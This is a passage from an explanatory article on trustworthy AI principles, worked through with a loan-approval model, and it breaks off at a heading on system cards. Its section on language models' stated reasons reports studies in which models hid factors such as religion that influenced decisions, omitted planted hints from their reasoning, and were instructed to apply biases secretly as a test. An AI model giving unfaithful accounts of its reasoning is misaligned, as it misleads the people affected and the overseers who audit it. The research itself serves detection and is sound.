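# Trustworthy AI principles: explainability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy, and the case for conformity

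## The five principles and the frameworks behind them

Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term for artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to rely on. Companies, governments and international bodies have published many frameworks that set out the properties such a system needs, variously called principles, pillars, requirements or characteristics. One common list has five: explainability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy. Roughly, people should be able to find out why a system produced an output, the system should keep working when conditions change, its makers should disclose how they built and tested it, it should not treat groups of people unjustly, and it should not leak personal data. One proposal would add a sixth, conformity, meaning assurance that the learning algorithm itself behaves as people expect.

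### Learners, models and risk

Most of the systems at issue are built with machine learning, in which a programmer supplies a *learner* instead of writing the rules directly, as in ordinary software. A learner is an algorithm that takes a set of examples, the *training data*, and returns a *model*, which is a function that turns an input into a prediction, a text or an action. The learner and the model are different objects, so a bank that retrains its system every month uses one learner but gets twelve models a year.

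Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debt and payment history, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender gives 9,000 records to the learner, which returns a model that approves or refuses new applicants. The lender keeps the other 1,000 as *test data*, to check the model on cases the learner was not given. This check is necessary because a model could score perfectly on the 9,000 training records just by storing them.

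A *loss* function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one counts 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A lender might prefer to count 5 for approving a loan that goes unpaid and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, because a default costs more than the lost interest. The *risk* of a model is its average loss over all the data it could meet:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, x an applicant's details, y whether that applicant would repay, ℓ the loss, and E the average over the whole population of applicants. Nobody has data on all of them, so the lender estimates the risk from the test data. If the model is wrong about 80 of the 1,000 test loans, the estimated risk under the simple loss is 8%, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way.

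That estimate holds only while new applicants resemble the old ones, and a recession can end the resemblance (a *distribution shift*). The estimate is also limited because the records cover only people the lender approved, and no record shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

Lists of desirable properties are older than the current wave of machine learning. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) traces them to research on trustworthy computing, which built on a 1999 report from the US National Academies. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which referred to an internal white paper with four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Over the next two decades the usual list for computing grew to reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability.

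For AI, Wing keeps all six and adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, and the ethical collection and use of data. She leaves the list open for others "yet to be identified". Her list is longer for AI because models differ from conventional programs. Engineers can mostly describe a conventional program in discrete logic, as a machine that moves from one definite state to the next. A model works with probabilities and depends on a sample of real-world data, and people may be unable to read it because a machine produced it. If a programmer writes the rule "refuse when debt exceeds half of income", anyone can see the reason for a refusal and argue about it. Explanation and fairness become more pressing with a model fitted to 9,000 records, because it may use a pattern that nobody chose or has noticed.

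Privacy is the only one of Microsoft's four pillars that is also named among the five AI principles. Robustness covers parts of two others, reliability and security. The fourth, business integrity, concerned the company rather than its product and has no counterpart among the five principles.

### Four lists compared

IBM calls the five principles its "pillars" and describes each one. An explainable system can explain how and why it reached a conclusion that matters to someone. Fairness is the equitable treatment of individuals or groups. A robust system handles abnormal inputs and malicious attacks without causing unintentional harm. Transparency lets users see how a service works and judge its strengths and limits. Privacy includes collecting only the minimum data necessary and telling people what happens to it.

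In IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, the researcher Kush Varshney applies these definitions to a model that approves mortgages. Even if the lender has locked its database, someone might still infer applicants' incomes by querying the trained model cleverly, which is a privacy failure specific to machine learning. A robust model would not fail at the start of a pandemic. In Varshney's account, the lender assesses the model for privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability, and achieves transparency by documenting the results for regulators and the public. But IBM does not separate transparency from explainability consistently, since the explainability entry on its own page of definitions begins with a call for systems to be transparent about what went into a recommendation.

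Public bodies drew up longer lists. An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The guidelines call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements. Unlike the later EU AI Act, they are not law. Also in spring 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation has five principles, which OECD members revised in 2024, and now has 47 adherents.

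The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations. "Risk" in the title has its everyday sense of possible harm, not average loss. The guide's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

The table compares the four lists. "No heading" means that a list has no item by that name, although the text under another item may mention the subject.

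| Theme | IBM | European Commission | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Explainability | Within transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Robustness | Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Within valid and reliable; also secure and resilient |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent |
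| Fairness | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Within human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Within human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
| Accuracy | No heading | Within technical robustness and safety | No heading | Within valid and reliable |
| Safety | No heading | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safe |
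| Accountability | No heading | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human oversight | No heading | Human agency and oversight | Within human rights and democratic values | No heading |
| Well-being of society and the environment | No heading | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No heading |

All four lists cover the five principles in some form and differ mostly in what else they include. Accountability is probably the most serious omission from the five. A lender could explain a wrongful refusal and disclose how it built the model without anyone being responsible for correcting the decision. The European Commission guidelines call for audits and accessible redress. The OECD includes a related duty under transparency, which is to give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it.

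Human oversight is also missing from the five principles. The EU guidelines distinguish between a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision, a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, and a human in command, who decides whether to use the system. In 2024, OECD members revised their principles to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that shows undesired behaviour. NIST does not list oversight separately, but its section on safety mentions human intervention and the ability to shut a system down.

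Accuracy is a less obvious omission. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for everything else, and considers an inaccurate system undesirable even if it is secure, transparent and protective of privacy. The five pillars seem to presuppose a competent model. That may suit a lender who already measures errors closely, but it makes the list a poor guide to whether to use a model at all.

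*Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) counted keywords in the principles set out in 100 documents published between 2017 and 2022 by governments, companies, universities and international organisations. Transparency was the most cited principle. Fairness, safety and security also had among the highest counts, and privacy and human rights appeared on every continent covered. The paper identified eleven principles that were both frequent and widespread: transparency, privacy, fairness, security, safety, responsibility, accountability, explainability, well-being, human rights and inclusiveness. These include all of IBM's five principles except robustness, though security and safety cover some of the same ground.

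The ranking deserves only moderate weight. Tidjon and Khomh searched for word stems in a spreadsheet, and their pattern for explainability would miss the word "explanation". They report that explainability is absent from South America, yet their sample includes a Colombian framework with "Explanation" among its principles. The sample also lists one Indian report and one from the engineering body IEEE twice each. The count also shows what organisations chose to write down, which is weak evidence about what makes a system safe to rely on.

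Published frameworks also change with politics. NIST notes that the White House instructed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change from its framework. On December 9, 2026, the agency released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, whose title replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (NIST, 2026).

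### From a principle to evidence

To test a loan model for fairness, someone has to turn the principle into a requirement, choose a metric for the requirement, set a threshold on the metric, and gather evidence that the model meets it. The choices made at each step are open to dispute.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and a model approves 600 of the men and 520 of the women. Of these applicants, 700 men and 600 women would repay, and the model approves 560 of those men and 480 of those women. If the requirement is that men and women should have equal chances of a loan, the natural metric is the gap in approval rates, which is 60% minus 52%, or 8 percentage points. If the requirement is that creditworthy men and women should have equal chances, the metric is the gap in approval rates among people who would repay, which is zero because the model approves 80% of both groups.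 The same decisions therefore look biased under the first requirement and even-handed under the second, and no calculation can determine which requirement is right.

IBM describes choosing a metric as the biggest challenge in selecting indicators, because each pillar has more than one metric, with different consequences for policy. Wing points out that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another. For other principles, it is hard to find any satisfactory metric. Varshney would ideally measure explainability by polling people, but accepts numerical stand-ins. Wing suspects that transparency and ethics may not be formalisable.

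The lender also has to choose a threshold. On the first metric, the model would pass if the lender tolerated a gap of 10 points but fail if it tolerated only 5. NIST gives no figures and leaves both the metrics and their precise thresholds to human judgement. That is defensible in a guide for every industry, since an error that is acceptable in a film recommendation may not be in a loan decision. But it also means two organisations can follow the same framework and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

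NIST uses the standards body ISO's definition of validation, which is confirmation, through "objective evidence", that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Such evidence can still be uncertain. With a thousand applicants in each group, the measured gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly lie on either side of both thresholds. Someone must decide whether the lender has to prove that the gap is small or a critic has to prove that it is large. The second metric has a worse problem because it depends on which refused applicants would have repaid, and the lender's records don't contain that information.

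Wing gives a compact way of writing down what a test or proof can establish:

D, M ⊨ P

The claim to be verified is that, given data D, the model M has the property P. In conventional verification, an engineer tries to prove that a program behaves properly for all inputs. But nobody expects a loan model to be fair or accurate for every conceivable population, so the person making the claim has to state which populations D covers. Wing points out that this can be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model, and the test would then have the same mistakes as the design. She suggests checking the description of the data separately, with statistical tools or, if it is simple enough, by hand.

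Who does the testing also matters. IBM compares assessing a model to inspecting a house, which an owner, an insurer, a buyer or a public authority may want for different reasons and at different times. In 2020 the EU expert group turned its requirements into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist that developers and deployers complete themselves. Self-assessment is cheap and can catch problems early, but a lender that chooses the metric, the threshold and the test data can easily choose ones that its model will pass.

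### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude one party takes towards another, and trustworthiness is whatever in the second party makes that attitude appropriate. Tidjon and Khomh use a common definition of trust, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Loan applicants may have complete trust in a model that is biased and leaks data, or no trust in a sound one. The frameworks tend to conflate the two concepts. IBM recommends transparency partly because it "reinforces trust", and the OECD calls trust a key enabler of digital transformation. A lender that wants customers has reason to raise trust regardless of its model's quality, and a well-presented factsheet might do that without improving the model's decisions.

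Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI". People rely on a shelf to hold their books but do not feel betrayed when it falls. Trusting a person seems to involve more than reliance. On one account, it involves presuming that the person means well. On another, trusting people makes them more willing to trust you in return. A loan model has no goodwill towards applicants and cannot return their trust. The philosopher Mark Ryan argues on such grounds that theories of trust are too closely modelled on human relationships to apply to AI, and that people can rely on AI but not, strictly speaking, trust it.

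C. Thi Nguyen's theory of trust does apply to objects. He describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope and attends to the climb. But this kind of trust is a bad goal for AI, because no one who deploys or regulates a loan model should stop questioning it, especially when such models can entrench old prejudices. The critics therefore argue that the goal of trustworthy AI is incoherent if trust means what it does between people, and negligent if it means no longer questioning the system.

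Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues argue that "trustworthy" need not mean the same thing for machines as it does for people. They suggest that a definition for AI could combine reliability with features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. A system would then be trustworthy if the evidence justified relying on it. This is close to how NIST already uses the term, and it means people can keep checking a system they call trustworthy.

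Critics dispute this too, at least where the evidence consists of error rates. If an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical model is right in 990, the model's verdict is not necessarily the better supported one when they disagree about a patient, because the counts leave out what kinds of errors each makes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man named Roger who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, observers would doubt that Roger knew what a cube was. Image classifiers do make errors of this kind. In a well-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda in ways that people could barely see, and a model labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. People can usually guess what kinds of mistakes another person will make, but they can't do this for a model.

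This is a good argument against treating one error rate as sufficient evidence, but a much weaker one against the idea of justified reliance. Testers can search for bizarre errors, and a loss function can penalize them more heavily. A loan model with only two possible answers also has fewer ways to make them than a system that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses. But testers cannot show that no bizarre errors remain, because any test covers a finite sample. Reliance on a model is therefore justified to a degree and for a stated use, and only as long as someone keeps checking the model.

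Part of the dispute is also about what people are supposed to trust. The EU guidelines apply the word both to the technology and to the people and institutions around it. Ordinary trust, which involves presuming goodwill and being able to assign blame, still makes sense towards a lender, an auditor or a regulator. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses has a grievance against the lender rather than the model. That grievance is a matter of accountability, which the five principles do not include.

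## Explainability: giving reasons for a model's outputs

An applicant who wants to challenge a refused loan needs to know why the model refused it. A lender can meet the principle of explainability by using a model simple enough to read, or by adding a method that explains the outputs of a model too complex to read.

### Readable models and added explanations

*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) counts linear regression and decision trees among the models that people can read directly. A linear model multiplies each feature (an input such as income or debt) by a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. But every extra feature makes a linear model harder to follow, and most readers cannot follow a random forest, which combines many trees, even if each tree is simple.

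In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the full rules of a criminal justice model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone the model labels a risk can see which rule applied and check the record behind it.

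The rules look like a rule of thumb, but they came from data. The learner, an algorithm named CORELS, looks for the list of rules f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the learner adds another rule only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS did it in under a minute on these data from Broward County, Florida.

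Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Researchers call explanations of such models *post-hoc* because a separate method produces them after training. The best-known methods are Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations. All three can explain a single prediction, and they can work with almost any model because they only need to feed it inputs and record its outputs.

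### Shapley values

Suppose a loan model uses two features, income and debt. It gives one applicant a score of 0.8, while the average applicant scores 0.5. Shapley values divide the difference of 0.3 between the two features. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a team's winnings among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned them into SHAP, a general method for explaining predictions.

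The method first needs a score for every combination of features. Write v(S) for the model's average score when only the features in the set S are available. For this applicant, v is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.7 with income alone, 0.4 with debt alone and 0.8 with both. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight, which makes the whole sum equal to the average change over every order in which the features could arrive. Two features can arrive in only two orders:

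| Order of arrival | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0 |

Income gets 0.3 and debt gets 0, even though the model used debt. Debt lowered the score by 0.1 when it came first and raised it by 0.1 when it followed income, so the two changes cancelled out. The model may treat debt as a warning sign in general but as evidence of a good repayment record in someone with this applicant's income. A Shapley value of zero therefore means only that a feature's contributions average to zero. It also does not predict what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt, because the calculation compares knowing this applicant's debt with not knowing it.

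The method does have a strong mathematical justification. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have these three properties. The numbers sum to the model's actual output (here 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8). Absent features get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, that feature's value does not fall. None of these properties guarantees that a feature with a value of zero had no influence.

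Computing exact values is also slow. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. A common shortcut treats the features as independent. For a loan model, this can mean averaging over very rare kinds of applicants, such as people with very low incomes and enormous debts.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shapley values mean what people expect only if the model is additive, which means that its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. This condition is strict, and the loan model fails it because debt's contribution depends on whether income is already available. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. Among similar patients, the Shapley value for age rose with age, which suggests that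 the model predicts higher risk for older patients. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The Shapley values of the other features can also change with age, and a plot of the Shapley values for age alone does not show this.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model with a simpler one that imitates it near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. To explain a refused loan, the software creates several thousand variations of the application and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to variations that are close to the original. Then it fits a linear model to the results, using only a few features, and reports the weights as the explanation. In symbols, the explanation is the simple model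 g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z a variation, and π(z) a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the application. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite once g uses more than a chosen number of features, so the explanation stays short.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applies it to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify posts from elsewhere. The test data had the same quirk, so the problem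 did not show up in the model's test accuracy. LIME is probably most useful in cases like this, where a developer who knows the subject can spot an absurd reason and fix the data.

A LIME explanation is less suitable as an official reason for a refusal. Someone has to choose how many variations to create, how quickly π shrinks and how many features to keep, and different choices can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty LIME introduces when it fits its linear model. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic, and show that one particular weighting makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model curves sharply even close to the case.

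### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. This explanation doesn't show how the model works internally, but it gives the applicant something to act on or dispute.

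To find such a statement, the software keeps the model f fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target score is y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The software raises λ step by step until the altered application's score is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and debts £2,000, a change of £5,000 counts as 0.5 for income and 2.5 for debt. This distance also favours changing few features, which keeps the advice short.

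A counterfactual can reveal that a model relies on an attribute the lender would not want it to use. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, and for some Black students the counterfactuals included a change of race to white. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many possible changes that would alter the decision.

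Acting on the advice is also risky because it may no longer hold when the applicant reapplies. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank rejects her application and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34, assuming that the advice still holds for someone two years older and that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false. The bank may also have retrained its model by then. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach a card stating the range over which the advice holds. On their sample card for a German credit model, the advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks, and it remains valid for any larger sum as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

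People do not always prefer the counterfactual explanation that requires the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. An applicant may find it easier to save for longer than to change jobs, but a distance formula accounts for this only if someone builds it in.

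### Measuring whether explanations work

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. For LIME, a tester can count how often the simple model agrees with the original on nearby cases. Agreement alone does not establish faithfulness, because two models can reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS never used race directly.

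A more direct check is to remove a feature and see how the output changes. In the loan example, hiding debt lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.7, so a reader who took debt's Shapley value of zero to mean "no influence" would be wrong. Another check is to apply the explanation method to an untrained model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. If a method's explanations look just as good when the model has learned nothing, they are poor evidence of what a trained model has learned.

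*Stability* means that similar cases get similar explanations. Günther and colleagues define it for Shapley values by choosing a region U around a case x₀ and a tolerance εⱼ for each feature. The values are stable if

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ for every feature j and every x in U

Stable explanations are not necessarily good ones, since a method that gave every applicant the same reason would be perfectly stable but useless. Shapley values add up to the model's output, so they cannot all stay steady where that output changes sharply. An unstable explanation may therefore accurately describe an erratic model, in which case the lender should fix the model.

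Neither measure shows whether an explanation helps anyone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with 28 participants, who predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations. The test used seven types of question, with 100 questions of each type. With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

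Hatherley and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of a model. When the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate, and they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made the combined performance of people and AI worse, and another in which empty explanations raised trust about as much as genuine ones. A lender would have to test its explanations on its own staff and applicants, and measure their decisions as well as their satisfaction.

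An explanation might be useful even to someone who doesn't fully understand it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under EU data protection law, some participants found a SHAP plot "uninformative" or too difficult. One nevertheless thought it would give customers a starting point for questions if they wanted to contest a decision.

### Language models' stated reasons

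A language model can write its own explanation. Many now produce a *chain of thought*, a series of written steps before the final answer. If a problem is too hard to solve without those steps, the model must do part of its reasoning in the text, and a reader can find mistakes in it. But the text is itself an output of the model, and information can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

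The alternative is to study the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A researcher can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to guess an applicant's sex from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To find out, the researcher alters the activations that represent sex and checks whether the decision changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found such a causal link between internal representations of demographic traits and biased decisions. This method can reveal a factor that the written reasoning omits, but it requires knowing which factor to look for and having access to the model's internals, which a refused applicant does not have.

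Arcuschin and colleagues tested written reasoning without examining the models' internals. They asked seven language models to act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed it. The researchers counted a factor as unstated if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

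Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. For two applications with identical finances, it wrote that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem in one and that good credit outweighed it in the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications that suggested proficiency in English by 4.8 points and those with a formal tone by 4.4 points, but usually did not give these as reasons. To test their method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the method detected 85% of them. The main weakness is that rewriting an application may change more than the intended factor. An automated quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may have passed.

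In a second type of experiment, researchers plant a hint in a question and, when it changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

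The acknowledgement rate also depended on which text a reader could see. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. The exact rates are also uncertain, because Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

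*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the use of hints to test faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though it had no effect. The acknowledgement rate is indeed not the same as faithfulness, since a summary can omit one influence and still report others accurately. But this does not help an applicant whose religion affected the decision and who receives an explanation that mentions only debt. Written reasoning that contains something improper can give a lender grounds for suspicion, but the omission of a factor is weak evidence that it played no part, at least for the models in these experiments, which newer ones have since overtaken.

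### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, she reasons, it could replace the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person receiving it cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

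Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all assessments will contain an error. On the Broward County data, the short rule list from CORELS was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

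This argument depends on how much less accurate readable models are. Rudin says the loss is often insignificant for tables of meaningful features, which describes most loan data. Later results partly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, the best black box scored 0.815 and a decision tree 0.787. On another, the best black box scored 0.638 and a decision tree only 0.448, but a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable reached 0.634. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent winner among those that sort cases into classes, so a poor result from one decision tree does not show that a lender needs a black box.

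Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that Rudin demands too much. Hatherley and colleagues point out that patients rely on doctors' explanations even though these often fail to match the mental process behind the doctors' judgements. An approximation can still help people predict a model's behaviour or notice its errors, as the radiology study suggests. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also compares models with human experts and concludes that researchers should validate explanations rather than abandon them. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is also too broad, because a counterfactual describes the model's output for one altered application, which the lender can verify exactly by running the model.

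The reply works better in a hospital than in a loan dispute. A radiologist and the maker of a diagnostic tool both want the right diagnosis, whereas a lender defending a refusal wants an explanation that will withstand a challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations of the same decision can differ with no principled way to choose between them, which makes them hard for the other side to contest. A lender could pick whichever method gives the most acceptable reason. It would have much less freedom to do this with a readable model, because the applicant could check the reason against the model's rules.

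For loan decisions based on a table of features, Rudin's weaker proposal seems easy to justify. Fitting several readable models is a small burden compared with the harm of refusals that nobody can check, and the lender would have to show how much accuracy its black box adds. The case for the proposal is weaker when the input is free text or images. No rule list can process an applicant's letter as well as a language model can, so a lender that wants to use such letters must either rely on imperfect explanations and direct tests of the model's behaviour, or have its staff read them.

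## Transparency: disclosing how a system was built and tested

Transparency means disclosing facts about the whole system, such as its data, design, tests, known limits, owner and intended use. Without this disclosure, someone who gets a good explanation of a refused loan still doesn't know which records the lender trained its model on, how often the model is wrong, or who is responsible for it.

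A lender can explain its decisions without being transparent about its system. If it uses a short list of rules, it can explain each refusal exactly by telling the applicant which rule applied. But if it keeps its records and test results private, outsiders can't discover that its 10,000 loan records cover only applicants it approved, or that the rules get 8% of test cases wrong. Another lender might publish the data, code and test results for a large neural network. Outsiders could then check its error rate, but they would have no readable reason for any particular refusal.

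The EU expert group's guidelines use the word "transparency" more broadly. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) summarises them as giving transparency three elements: traceability (documenting the data and processes behind a system's outputs), explainability, and communication (telling people that a model is in use).

### Documents for data, models and services

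A *datasheet* describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it for public datasets and for those behind commercial models. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) lists its contents as the data's origin, main characteristics and relevant regulations, and more subjective matters such as possible bias, strengths and weaknesses, and suggested uses. Its likely reader is a developer deciding whether to train a model on the data. In a datasheet for the lender's records, the most useful entry would state that the records omit everyone the lender refused.

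A *model card* describes a trained model. The 2019 paper that introduced model cards set out nine categories: basic details of the model, its intended use, training data, test data, metrics, "factors", quantitative analyses, ethical questions, and warnings or advice for users. "Factors" are the groups and conditions across which performance might vary, such as the applicant's sex or the type of loan, and the quantitative analyses report the metrics for each of them. The lender's card would show an approval rate of 80% for both creditworthy men and creditworthy women. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord report a concern that such cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. One alternative is a certification label, which summarises an audit for ordinary users but leaves out the detail a critic would need to dispute the label.

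IBM's *FactSheets* describe a finished service, which may combine several models. A speech translation service, for example, might use one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. Arnold and colleagues argue that documenting each part is not enough, because components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins, how it might respond to situations nobody tested, and what customers should not use it for. The main readers are software developers who buy the service and may know much less about machine learning than the people who built it.

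The FactSheet format copies the *supplier's declaration of conformity*, a supplier's written assurance that its product meets a standard. "Conformity" here means meeting a written requirement, not the proposed sixth principle. Suppliers usually run the tests for these declarations themselves, but in the United States an approved laboratory must test children's products. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, and warned that requiring outside testing before the requirements had matured could hold back a new industry.

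### System cards and notices

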